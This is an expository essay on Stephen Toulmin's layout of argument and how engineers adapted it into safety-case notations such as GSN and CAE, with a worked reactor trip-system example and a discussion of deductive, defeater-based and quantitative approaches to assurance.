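# Toulmin's model of argument and safety cases, from engineering to AI

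## Toulmin's layout of an argument

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a guide for defence projects, adds that the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid.

Anyone who has to judge such a document needs to know what the parts of an argument are and how each can fail. When safety engineers devised the notations now known as GSN and CAE in the 1990s, they drew partly on *The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Toulmin attacked the assumption, which he found in most English-speaking academic philosophers of the time, that any significant argument can be put into formal terms as a strict deduction, like those in Euclid's geometry. In a deduction, true premises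 guarantee a true conclusion. Most arguments that people rely on in a courtroom or a laboratory offer no such guarantee, and Toulmin thought the fault lay with the standard rather than the arguments.

Philosophers disliked the book. Peter Strawson condemned it in the BBC's weekly journal, and a colleague of Toulmin's at Leeds called it "Toulmin's anti-logic book". Its readers were lawyers, scientists, psychologists and, above all, American teachers of speech communication, who coined the name "the Toulmin model". Toulmin later wrote that he had never had such a model in mind.

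Toulmin started from the law court. The third essay of his *The Uses of Argument* lists different kinds of statements made during a case, including testimony, interpretations of a statute, claims to exemption and verdicts. Suppose a prosecutor says that a man called Wilkinson broke the Road Traffic Acts. Two policemen testify that they timed him at 45 miles an hour in a built-up area, where the law forbids more than 30. Both the testimony and the law help to convict Wilkinson, but his lawyer would attack them in entirely different ways, and a logic that calls both "premises" hides this difference. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that by the end of the book Toulmin regarded jurisprudence as the example logic ought to follow, rather than just an analogy.

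### The six parts

Toulmin built his layout from a conversation in which one person asserts something and another keeps challenging it. Each new kind of challenge requires a new kind of statement. His running example is about the nationality of a man named Harry.

The *claim* is the statement that the speaker has to establish, such as "Harry is a British subject." The challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?" The speaker answers with the *data*, the facts offered in support, such as "Harry was born in Bermuda." If the challenger disputes that fact, the speaker has to settle it in a preliminary argument before returning to the original argument.

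A challenger who accepts the fact may still ask, "How do you get there?" More facts will not help, since the same question would arise about them. The speaker needs a *warrant*, a general rule that justifies the step from data to claim. Here the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, an encyclopedia entry from the French national research centre (CNRS), shows how much the claim depends on the warrant by substituting a different one. Given a rule about Bermuda's hot, damp summers, the same birthplace supports the claim that Harry knows how to behave in a humid climate.

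The warrant holds only "generally", so the speaker must add a *qualifier*, here "presumably", to show how firmly the claim stands. Toulmin has no stock question for this stage, but in CNRS's reconstruction the challenger objects that special facts may make Harry an exception. The speaker answers with the qualifier and with the *rebuttal*, which states the circumstances in which the warrant does not apply. Here, it would not apply if both of Harry's parents were aliens or if he had become a naturalised American.

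Harry's birth in Bermuda creates the presumption that he is British. Knowing that his parents were not aliens only removes one way in which that presumption could fail, and creates no presumption of its own here. Toulmin therefore refused to treat the parents' nationality as another datum, in a passage that Verheij singles out.

Last, the challenger may ask why anyone should accept the warrant. The answer is the *backing*, here the British statutes on nationality. The full argument is as follows: Harry was born in Bermuda; so, presumably, he is a British subject, since people born there generally are, on account of the nationality statutes, unless his parents were both aliens or he has taken American citizenship.

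Warrant and backing are the two parts that readers most often confuse. Another of Toulmin's examples shows the difference: Petersen is a Swede; scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics; so, almost certainly, Petersen is not a Roman Catholic. The middle statement is ambiguous. It may report a statistic, which is backing. *Toulmin's Analytic Arguments* (2010) gives Toulmin's expanded version of this reading: the proportion of Roman Catholic Swedes is less than 5%. Or it may be a rule for drawing conclusions about individuals, which is a warrant: one may take it that a Swede is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Someone can accept the statistic but refuse to apply the warrant to Petersen, for instance because he teaches at a Catholic seminary, or because the consequences of a wrong guess about him would be too serious to accept a 5% risk.

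### Substantial arguments and their fields

Toulmin's criticism of formal logic rests on a distinction between analytic and substantial arguments. He called an argument analytic if the backing for its warrant already contains the information in the conclusion, and substantial if it does not. For example, a speaker might argue that Anne has red hair because she is one of Jack's sisters and all Jack's sisters have red hair. If the speaker can see all the sisters now, the argument is analytic, because the conclusion only repeats part of what the speaker sees. If the speaker checked the sisters' hair last year, the argument is substantial, because Anne may have dyed hers since and the conclusion goes beyond the backing. Toulmin held that nearly all practical arguments are substantial, and that logicians had taken their standards from the rare analytic ones.

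*Toulmin's Analytic Arguments* finds two main tests for the division in the book and shows that they disagree. By one test, an argument is analytic if stating the data, backing and conclusion together produces a mere repetition. By the other, it is analytic if checking the backing would involve checking the conclusion. The Petersen argument fails the first test and passes the second, because a full count of Swedish Catholics would have to include Petersen. Worse, so does the absurd argument that Petersen almost certainly *is* a Catholic because fewer than 5% of Swedes are. *Toulmin's Analytic Validity* (Botting, 2016) defends the notion as coherent, but makes analytic validity close to the ordinary semantic validity that logicians already recognise. Toulmin's definition therefore cannot support the claims he based on it. The simpler observation that good arguments often reach conclusions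 their evidence does not contain does not depend on that definition.

For Toulmin, whether a substantial argument is good depends on its backing rather than its form. He compared three warrants, which let a speaker infer that a given whale is a mammal, that someone from Bermuda is British, and that someone from Saudi Arabia is Muslim. The warrants look alike, but a system of classification backs the first, statutes back the second, and a statistical record backs the third. What counts as acceptable backing varies from one field to the next, although the layout stays the same.

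The worry about this thesis is that it lets each field judge its own arguments. *Introduction* (Hitchcock and Verheij, 2006), the opening chapter of a volume on the Toulmin model, describes several attempts to avoid this. James Freeman, for example, would drop fields and sort warrants by how people learn that they are reliable, whether a priori, from experience, from the rules of an institution or by evaluation. In *Toulmin's Warrants*, David Hitchcock (2002) accepts a more modest version of the thesis, in which some warrants belong to an organised body of knowledge such as law and others are rough generalisations from common experience. For example, a jealous husband sees his wife walk to the bus stop with a colleague and concludes that she is having an affair, using a generalisation that is false and belongs to no discipline.

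### Whether a warrant is only an unstated premise

Many commentators have regarded the warrant as just an unstated premise. Stating it and removing "generally" turns Harry's case into a textbook deduction: everyone born in Bermuda is a British subject; Harry was born in Bermuda; so Harry is a British subject. Any remaining doubt is then about the premises, where a critic can look for it. On this view, Toulmin gave new names to existing concepts. The computer scientist John Rushby has since made a related case for deductive safety arguments.

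A second complaint is that people cannot tell data and warrants apart in practice. Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Tjark Kruiger made it in 1984 by reversing the Harry example. When asked what she has to go on, their speaker cites the rule about Bermuda, and when asked how she reaches her conclusion, she answers that Harry was born there. Hitchcock replied that the complaint should be tested on real arguments, and took 50 at random from the English-language monographs in a university library. In 49 of them he had no difficulty separating the grounds from a general rule that would justify the step to the conclusion. This result counters the claim that the distinction is often hard to draw, but Hitchcock sorted the arguments himself and already accepted the distinction, so it does not show how often two analysts would agree.

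The deeper reply comes from a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles gives the Tortoise two premises, *p* and *if p then q*. The Tortoise accepts both but declines to accept *q*. Achilles adds a third premise, that if *p* and *if p then q* are both true, then *q* is true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still declines to accept *q*, so Achilles needs a fourth premise to connect the first three with *q*, and so on without end. On one common reading, a rule of inference is something a reasoner follows, and writing it down as another premise is no substitute for following it. Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, grants that this reading faces difficulties but keeps its main insight, and concludes that arguments by their nature presuppose something they do not state.

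Carroll's regress shows that every argument depends on at least one rule that is not among its premises, but not that this rule must be the one about Bermuda, as Toulmin needs. A defender of deduction can move the Bermuda rule into the premises and leave only a rule of pure logic outside them, and the regress is then no further objection to the Harry deduction. The regress also causes trouble for defenders of the warrant. Hitchcock holds that anyone who argues implicitly claims that the conclusion follows from the grounds. According to Botting (2021), Gilbert Plumer argued in 2018 that no such "inference-claims" exist, because they would start Carroll's regress.

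The better case for warrants rests on exceptions and generality. The premise "everyone born in Bermuda is a British subject" is false, because some people born there had alien parents. Restoring "generally" makes the premise true, but it no longer follows deductively that Harry is a British subject. Adding a premise that no exception applies to Harry repairs the deduction, but then somebody has to know that the list of exceptions is complete, which is the doubt Toulmin's rebuttal was there to record. The argument can therefore be made deductive, but the uncertainty moves into a premise that is harder to establish than anything in the original.

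Hitchcock points out that the weakest premise that would make an argument deductively valid is merely that its premises are not true while its conclusion is false. Nobody would offer that as a reason. People have in mind a more general rule, one that would cover Jane and George, born in Bermuda, as well as Harry. Often several such rules would serve. If someone argues that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, the rule might concern alcohol in particular, or anything legal, or social standing of any kind. The useful question is therefore whether any rule that would license the step has good support, not which one premise the speaker "really" left out. In *Inference Claims*, Hitchcock (2011) later stated more exactly that a conclusion follows only if some acceptable general rule, one that would also hold in hypothetical cases, rules out accepting the premises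 while the conclusion is unacceptable, either definitively or with a qualification such as "probably".

Hitchcock also conceded that a sentence's form does not settle which part it plays in an argument. A driving instructor who says "if you step on the brakes, your wheels will lock" is using a general conditional as data. Because speakers usually leave their warrants unsaid, and more than one may fit, Hitchcock concluded that a warrant generally has no place in a diagram of the argument and comes up instead when somebody evaluates the argument. This departs considerably from Toulmin's layout, which puts the warrant under the arrow. On either account, though, a critic of the Harry argument would check the same statutes and ask the same questions about Harry's parents.

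### What the layout leaves out

Toulmin offered a way to lay out arguments but no criteria for evaluating them, as Hitchcock (2005) observes in *Good Reasoning on the Toulmin Model*. A textbook that Toulmin later wrote with two colleagues lists eight merits of a good argument, including sufficient grounds and solid backing, but Hitchcock finds these conditions underdeveloped. One of his own conditions is that the grounds must include all the relevant information that the reasoner could practically obtain. Toulmin's diagram cannot show whether an argument meets this condition. It shows only the data somebody chose to present, so an argument that omits a damaging test result looks as complete as one that had none to report.

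Toulmin's layout does not measure how strong an argument is. For Toulmin, a speaker who says that something is "probably" so commits to it guardedly, which tells a listener how to take the claim without giving it a number. Freeman, in *Argument Strength, the Toulmin Model, and Ampliative Probability*, had to add a separate theory of inductive probability to determine when such an argument is strong enough.

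The gap matters more in long arguments. A disputed datum can always become the claim of a further argument, and Alspaugh links whole layouts this way in *Toulmin's Structure of Arguments*, using examples from the textbook. But Toulmin gave no rule for how doubt passes along the chain. If ten independent steps each hold 95% of the time, all ten hold only about 60% of the time, and marking each layout "almost certainly" doesn't show this. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), which covers structured arguments of this kind for computer security, likewise notes that Toulmin's scheme resembles them but has limitations in complex cases.

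Backing has no stopping rule either. A challenger can ask what supports the statute or the census, and then what supports that. Toulmin's answer was that people in any field must take some warrants for granted to argue at all. This works well enough in nationality law, because a court can close the question. In a field with neither such an authority nor a long record of cases, the layout still includes backing, but its users have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

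## How engineers turned the layout into safety-case notations

British nuclear operators were writing safety cases before engineers began to cite Toulmin. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the practice to the years after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the legal requirement to 1965. These early cases were prose narratives in which engineers described a plant's design and gave their reasons for it.

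The idea spread to other industries through two official inquiries. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals rather than prescribe methods. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, whose inquiry reported in 1990, endorsed Robens's approach and recommended safety cases for the offshore industry.

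Regulations that set goals require arguments that prescriptive rules do not. A manufacturer required to drill rivet holes rather than punch them only has to show that it drilled them. If the law requires a safe boiler instead, the manufacturer has to explain why its methods are good enough. Robens and Cullen gave industry this duty, but companies still had to decide how to structure the explanation.

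Prose turned out to be a poor way to present safety arguments. In *Safety Case Development* (1995), Wilson, Kelly and McDermid of the University of York reported that they had needed to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied to find its argument. The argument was often convincing once they had found it, and they did not think most cases were flawed. But much of the reasoning was known only to a few key people on each project, and an outside reviewer had to reconstruct it.

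### Adelard and York

Computers had already made the problem pressing in the late 1970s, when the UK was considering the American pressurised water reactor, which had a computer-based shutdown system. According to Rushby, engineers working on the British safety case had no good way to fit computers into it, so they began to require an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop, later of the consultancy Adelard, were among those who worked on the protection system for the resulting plant, Sizewell B.

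Adelard's own papers differ on how much its notation, CAE, owes to Toulmin. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (2004), Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra said they based their approach on Toulmin's work and their experience at Sizewell B and elsewhere. In *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010), Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that the approach was similar to Toulmin's "although developed somewhat independently". They traced it from Sizewell B through a European research project, SHIP, to the manual Adelard published in 1998. Both accounts could be right if the engineers already had the practice and found a vocabulary for it in Toulmin, but this is only a plausible reading.

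Toulmin's influence is clearer in the University of York's notation. *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a history the university wrote for Britain's national assessment of research, describes a project called ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager) that tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases. Its industrial users found they needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction. In a successor project in the early 1990s, the York researchers therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering, in which engineers divide what a system must achieve into smaller and smaller goals. This produced GSN, and Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis gave the notation clear definitions and a step-by-step method.

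Hawkins (2025), also from York, writes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that all safety argument notations build on Toulmin's foundations. This is a fair description of GSN, as long as it doesn't exclude GSN's second source. For CAE, it is a stronger claim than Bloomfield and Bishop made in 2010.

### What became of the six parts

Bishop and colleagues themselves matched CAE to Toulmin's layout. For GSN, the best authority is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which users of the notation maintain through the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group. The table compares both notations with Toulmin's layout.

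| Toulmin | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Goal |
| Data | Evidence, which can include sub-claims | Solution (a reference to evidence) or sub-goals |
| Warrant | Argument | Strategy, which is optional |
| Backing | Argument, merged with the warrant | Justification attached to a strategy |
| Qualifier | No element | No element |
| Rebuttal | No element | No element at first; a challenge since 2021 |

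Bishop and colleagues listed only grounds, claims, warrants and backing in their summary of Toulmin's scheme, omitting the qualifier and rebuttal. When they matched these four parts to CAE, they put warrant and backing together under "argument". A reader of a CAE case therefore has to separate the rule from its support within a passage of prose.

Adelard relied on prose because Bloomfield and Bishop thought context and assumptions were too complicated for a purely graphical treatment. They said such a treatment would go against the spirit of Toulmin, but admitted that in practice people seldom made the argumentation explicit. The closest thing to a qualifier in CAE is a distinction between kinds of argument. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer a deterministic argument, such as a formal proof, to a statistical one, and a statistical one to an appeal to good working practices.

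GSN has a separate box for the warrant, called the strategy, but the meaning of that box has changed. In 1995, Wilson and colleagues described a strategy as a rule to invoke in solving goals, which is close to Toulmin's warrant. In the 2021 standard, a strategy only describes an inference. A goal may rest directly on sub-goals, and with or without a strategy between them, the diagram means that if the sub-goals are true, so is the goal. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises authors to add a strategy wherever the step would otherwise be unclear, but a diagram with no strategies, and therefore no stated warrants, is still correct GSN.

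An author cannot use a strategy at the bottom of the diagram, because the standard allows a strategy to link a goal to other goals but not to a solution. Toulmin's layout began with the step from evidence to claim, and core GSN has no element for stating the warrant there. An author can attach a justification to the goal, but a justification is meant to explain why the goal is there or why it has that wording.

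Under the standard's formal definitions, true sub-goals are "sufficient to establish" the goal above them. But its guidance describes safety arguments as generally inductive, which means that true premises make the conclusion only probable, and the basic diagram has no qualifier to show how probable. Hawkins, who uses an insulin pump as an example, regards "adequately" in "adequately safe" as a qualification of the claim. However, that word describes how safe the engineers claim the pump is. Toulmin's qualifier would show whether they are almost certain or only fairly confident of that claim.

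GSN adds hierarchy and context. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three context boxes identify the pump and define "adequately safe" and "routine". A strategy then divides the argument by hazard, with one sub-goal each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The engineers keep dividing the goals until evidence can support each one directly. GSN thus makes chaining arguments, which Toulmin only allowed for, the normal way to build a case.

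GSN authors can also attach assumptions, which are statements they deliberately leave unsupported. One of the standard's examples is that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. An assumption like this deals with exceptions, as Toulmin's rebuttal does, but it supposes that there are none instead of naming one.

### A worked example

A trip system shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings call for it. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a reactor operator that offered to demonstrate statistically that its software-based trip system failed on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, using a simulator to generate realistic demands. The target was modest because there were other lines of defence, including a simpler backup system without software. The tests were separate from the licensing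 process, which relied on qualitative arguments.

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on a demand. If demands are independent, the probability that it handles *N* of them without failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. A system that just misses the target, with *p* = 0.001, would pass all *N* tests with probability 0.999^*N*. The engineers choose *N* so that this probability is no greater than the doubt they will accept. For 99% confidence the accepted doubt is 0.01, so *N* must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.999, or about 4,602.9, which means they need 4,603 tests without a failure.

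In Toulmin's form, the argument starts with the evidence that the system handled 4,603 simulated demands without failure. From this we can conclude, with 99% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. A run of successes this long supports that conclusion because of the statistical model, unless the tests were unrepresentative, a failure went undetected or somebody has since changed the software.

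In GSN, the same argument might look like this:

- Goal 1: The trip system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.
  - Context: A demand is a set of sensor readings that requires a shutdown.
  - Strategy: Argument by statistical inference from failure-free tests.
    - Justification: 0.999^4603 is less than 0.01.
    - Assumption: Demands are statistically independent.
    - Goal 2: The system handled 4,603 simulated demands without a recorded failure. Solution: the test log.
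    - Goal 3: The simulated demands are representative of real ones. Solution: a study of the simulator.
    - Goal 4: The test procedure detects every failure. Solution: a review of the procedure.
    - Goal 5: The installed software is the version that passed the tests. Solution: version records.

The three rebuttals have become goals 3 to 5, which has the practical advantage that somebody now has to find evidence against each exception. But the GSN version also puts the version records on the same level as the test results, which Toulmin refused to do with the nationality of Harry's parents. Perfect version records give no reason by themselves to think that the system works. The GSN version also leaves out any exception that the author never thought of.

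The 99% has moved into the justification as its complement, 0.01. The author could write it into goal 1 instead, but the notation has no rule for carrying it up to the goals above. Littlewood and Wright warn that people are likely to treat a system that has passed such a test as if its failure probability were simply 1 in 1,000, which they call dangerously misleading. In their Bayesian analysis, which assumes no prior information about *p*, there is still a 1% chance that the true probability is higher, and the test does not show how much higher.

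They also show why software changes need care. A system that fails once could still reach 99% confidence after 6,636 demands in total. But a regulator would not accept a known fault, so the engineers have to fix it and test again. Restarting the original test ignores the failure, and a team allowed to keep retrying would eventually pass with any system that sometimes works. Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian rule takes the failure into account, so the repaired system has to handle another 5,635 demands without failure if the first version failed on the 1,000th demand, or 6,634 if it failed on the first. The rule does not allow for the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault.

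### Confidence arguments and challenges

Goals 3 and 4 in the example are about the tests rather than the trip system. In a large case, such claims can make the argument about the hazards hard to find. In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, moving them into a separate confidence argument, which gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. The safety argument then contains only claims about the system and its parts. Bishop and colleagues had suggested a similar division in 2004, with one tree of claims about the system's behaviour and another about the quality of the case.

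An assurance claim point, drawn as a black rectangle on a link in the safety argument, shows where a confidence argument applies. It can go on the link between a goal and its evidence, where core GSN allows no strategy. For the trip system, a confidence argument at that point would have to give reasons for trusting the test log, identify the remaining doubts and show that they are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways software testing can mislead, including a faulty method of judging the results, testing the wrong version, and data corrupted before analysis.

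This gives the backing its own place again, but it doesn't restore the qualifier. Hawkins and colleagues keep their confidence arguments qualitative and leave numbers to those who find them useful. They also offer a stopping rule, which Toulmin's layout lacked. Safety-case writers should continue until no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence gives positive support. This is a low standard, since such evidence can still be weak, and the writers have to argue separately that the remaining doubts are acceptable.

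Version 3 of the GSN standard adopted assurance claim points and added challenges, the closest equivalent to Toulmin's rebuttal. A dashed arrow connects a counter-claim or counter-evidence to what it disputes, which can be any box or link in the diagram. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross over the target to mark it as defeated. Someone else may then dispute the challenge itself.

Suppose a reviewer discovers that the simulator never produced one common type of demand. The test log is still accurate, so the reviewer should dispute what the engineers inferred from it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against confusing a challenge to the evidence with a challenge to the inference. If several sub-goals support a goal with no strategy between them, the reviewer has to insert a strategy to have something to challenge. A GSN author can leave a warrant unstated until somebody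 disputes it, much as Toulmin's speaker states one only when asked "How do you get there?"

A GSN challenge only partly resembles Toulmin's rebuttal. Toulmin's speaker names the exceptions while making the claim, whereas a GSN challenge appears only if somebody thinks to raise it. The cross also marks an inference as defeated, and there is no mark for one that a challenge has only weakened. Hawkins doubts that more notation is the answer. His 2025 method instead requires developers to stop after each level of the argument, look for possible challenges and deal with them before continuing.

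### Where engineers use the notations

According to Bloomfield and Bishop, explicit safety cases were required by 2010 for military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power. These requirements did not necessarily call for GSN or CAE, and there are fewer figures on how widely the notations themselves are used.

The best figures on the use of GSN are for defence. In 1997 a Ministry of Defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, became the first to require a safety case specifically for software. Adelard drafted the wording. GSN later became the dominant notation in the sector. York's history, which dates from about 2013, cites a report by Adelard that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN. It also reports 3,000 licensed users of Adelard's diagram software, most of whom used it for GSN. Both organisations had an interest in showing wide use, since York was demonstrating the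 impact of its research and Adelard sells the software.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority drafted goal-based rules for air traffic management software in 1998. York reports that a 2006 manual from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, requires GSN arguments in safety case reports. The evidence is weaker for railways, where a 2013 international handbook calls GSN a "useful technique". Rushby reports, without giving figures, that structured arguments gained more acceptance in the nuclear industry in Britain than in the rest of Europe.

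Civil aircraft software mostly follows a different approach. Its developers work to DO-178C, a set of guidelines issued in 2011 that lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. The guidelines specify the evidence developers must produce but not the argument for why it is enough. Rushby assumes the committee that wrote them had such an argument in mind, and Michael Holloway of NASA has been reconstructing it. In Toulmin's terms, the developers supply data under warrants that the committee never wrote down. A developer who wants to use a different method therefore has to justify it without a stated rationale for the standard methods to compare it with. DO-178C names an assurance case, which extends the structured argument of a safety case to properties other than safety, as one way to provide that justification.

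## Whether a structured argument shows that a system is safe

In his 2015 report, Rushby calls Toulmin's continuing influence on safety cases "unfortunate" because Toulmin gave up a useful principle of logic. Someone who knows *A* and that *A* implies *B* can conclude *B* whatever *A* and *B* stand for, so a reviewer can check the reasoning separately from the subject matter. Toulmin joined the two by making a warrant's quality depend on backing from its own field.

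Rushby concedes that this has some appeal in ethics or aesthetics, where people may dispute the whole basis of the debate. But engineers' doubts about a reactor or an aircraft are doubts about the world, so in his view they belong in the premises and give no reason to change the logic.

### The case for deductive steps

At the bottom of a safety case, evidence supports a claim. For example, test results might support the claim that some software is correct. Rushby accepts that this step is never certain. Reviewers weigh the evidence, and once it passes some threshold, they treat the claim as a "settled fact". Higher up, claims support other claims, and Rushby wants every step there to be deductive.

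In an inductive step, several claims suggest a conclusion without guaranteeing it. He argues that there must be some further statement, *a*, that would close the gap, because otherwise the step would be a fallacy. If the engineers know anything about *a*, they should add it to the argument. If they know nothing about it, they cannot say how much doubt it leaves. They also cannot remove the doubt by adding more reasons for confidence, because nobody can tell when there are enough.

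This moves too quickly from not knowing what is missing to not knowing how often something is missing. A company might know from past projects that its hazard analyses overlook a serious hazard one time in 20, without knowing what the latest one overlooked. Rushby could reply that this record belongs in the safety case, as evidence for or against a claim that the hazard list is complete. Including it would not reduce the doubt, but it would give reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

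The reactor trip system described earlier shows what he is asking for. To make the step from its four supporting claims to its conclusion deductive, the engineers would have to add a fifth claim, that nothing else could make the tests misleading. They would also have to include the 99% in the conclusion, because the tests do not guarantee the failure rate itself.

It is hard to see how anyone could establish that nothing else could go wrong. Philosophers of science call this the problem of provisos. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or somebody is hammering one end flat, and so on indefinitely. In a safety case, the missing provisos include the hazards nobody thought of. Rushby admits that no one can rule them out and that, philosophically, it is "hubris" to claim to have found all the ones that matter, but he defends the claim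 on practical grounds. An author who says that no other conditions matter invites reviewers to find one, whereas an author who writes "under these conditions, and perhaps others" commits to very little.

Patrick Graydon, now at NASA, is less impressed. His *Formal Assurance Arguments* considers an argument that engineers identified hazards adequately and managed each one, so all hazards are under control. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" makes the argument deductive, but only moves the uncertainty into that premise, as in the example of Harry's nationality.

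The dispute is therefore mostly about where to record a doubt that both sides accept. Rushby's choice helps reviewers, but once a claim counts as a settled fact, the steps above it rely on it without the qualifier that Toulmin would have attached.

Deductive cases may also be very hard to build. Rushby answers that this may reflect how hard it is to show that a system is safe. People writing a safety case can choose their intermediate claims, much as mathematicians choose lemmas, and if no good argument is available, they should change the design. In 2015 he called the proposal radical and left open whether it was feasible.

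### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Five years later Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, turned the proposal into a method with the slightly softer rule that steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They start from CAE but allow only a few standard types of step. A step can have a *side claim*, which states the condition that makes it valid, such as that a list of hazards is complete. This is close to Toulmin's rebuttal, stated positively. Early in a project, software tools could add a side claim that reads only "something missing here", which stays visible until the engineers deal with it.

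Evidence has to meet a stricter test too. It must be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The result is 0.8 if the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but zero if both are 0.9, however impressive the evidence looks. Suppose engineers checked their method of judging test results against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed. The old check would have come out well whether or not the method handles the new requirements, so it isn't evidence that the method does. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise people to ask informally whether the evidence would look as good if the claim were false, rather than assign probabilities.

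The engineers then search for defeaters. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence is good enough for the claim, and a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. These terms come from the epistemologist John Pollock, and readers of Toulmin may confuse them because his "rebuttal" is usually closer to an undercutting defeater. The case succeeds when the engineers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may knowingly accept some small doubts after examining them. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a different team to write a *countercase*, an argument that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

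It is hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no criterion exists for deciding that a set of defeaters is complete. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, describe the search as unstructured and offer seven broad categories to guide it. John Goodenough and colleagues proposed measuring confidence by the share of defeaters that an argument survives, but Rushby pointed out that an author could raise the score by listing many similar, easily answered objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of the same "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each defeater was included or dismissed.

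Few practitioners seem to have adopted Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

### Checking arguments by machine

If an argument's steps are deductive, a computer can check them once engineers have translated the argument into symbols. Graydon surveyed proposals to formalise safety and security arguments in this and other ways. He searched four digital libraries, looking at no more than the first 60 results when there were many, and found 72 candidate papers, of which 20 met his criteria. The newest of the 20 was from 2014. He selected and read the papers alone, so he may have missed some, but he wanted to know what people had proposed, not how many supported each idea.

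Several of the papers claimed or speculated that formalisation would help, but none gave substantial evidence that it did, or even that it would solve a problem engineers actually have. According to Graydon, only Rushby said plainly that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed experiments.

One paper did cite evidence of a problem. It cited a review by William Greenwell and colleagues that found 45 fallacies of seven kinds in three real safety arguments, most often the use of reasons that did not suit the claim. But a proof checker can detect only mistakes of logical form, and none of the seven kinds was strictly a mistake of that sort. Graydon illustrates the difference with a fictional Desert Bank. Given that banks are next to rivers and that Desert Bank is a bank, a computer will prove that Desert Bank is next to a river, even though "bank" means something different in each premise.

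Formalisation may also leave managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors unable to read the argument. Graydon's findings suggest that the errors that matter most are in the premises, where people have to find them. These findings are compatible with Rushby's advice to write deductive steps in ordinary language.

### Why confidence is hard to calculate

A regulator deciding whether to license a system might reasonably want a number in place of Toulmin's "probably". If an argument has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of holding, multiplying gives the earlier figure of about 60% for all ten. If the steps are not independent, the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two steps can fail together, because the ten 5% chances of failure then add up, and 95% if the steps either all hold or all fail. Each of these figures is only the chance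 that the argument holds, and the system may be safe even if one of the steps is wrong.

Overall confidence falls further in large cases. With 100 claims at 99% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 37%, and adding the doubts gives a guaranteed minimum of zero. Researchers have therefore proposed more elaborate methods. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) tested 12 of them, described in 15 papers. Most used either Bayesian networks, which calculate how probabilities depend on one another, or theories that track belief and uncertainty separately. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each paper's own example and then changed it to see whether the answer still made sense.

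Nine of the 12 methods produced implausible results. The other three did not pass the test, because two came without a reproducible example and the third's example was unsuitable for the purpose.

One argument that a system was safe relied partly on a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method scored how well the evidence supported an argument covering 21 hazards. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.08.

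Graydon and Holloway accept that a few bad examples do not prove that a method usually fails. But they argue that its proponents have to show that it works, and they found little attempt to do so. One team tested its method on 31 master's students, but used the same data to set the method's parameters and to assess its accuracy. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its approach would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed, but their opinion does not show that the approach works.

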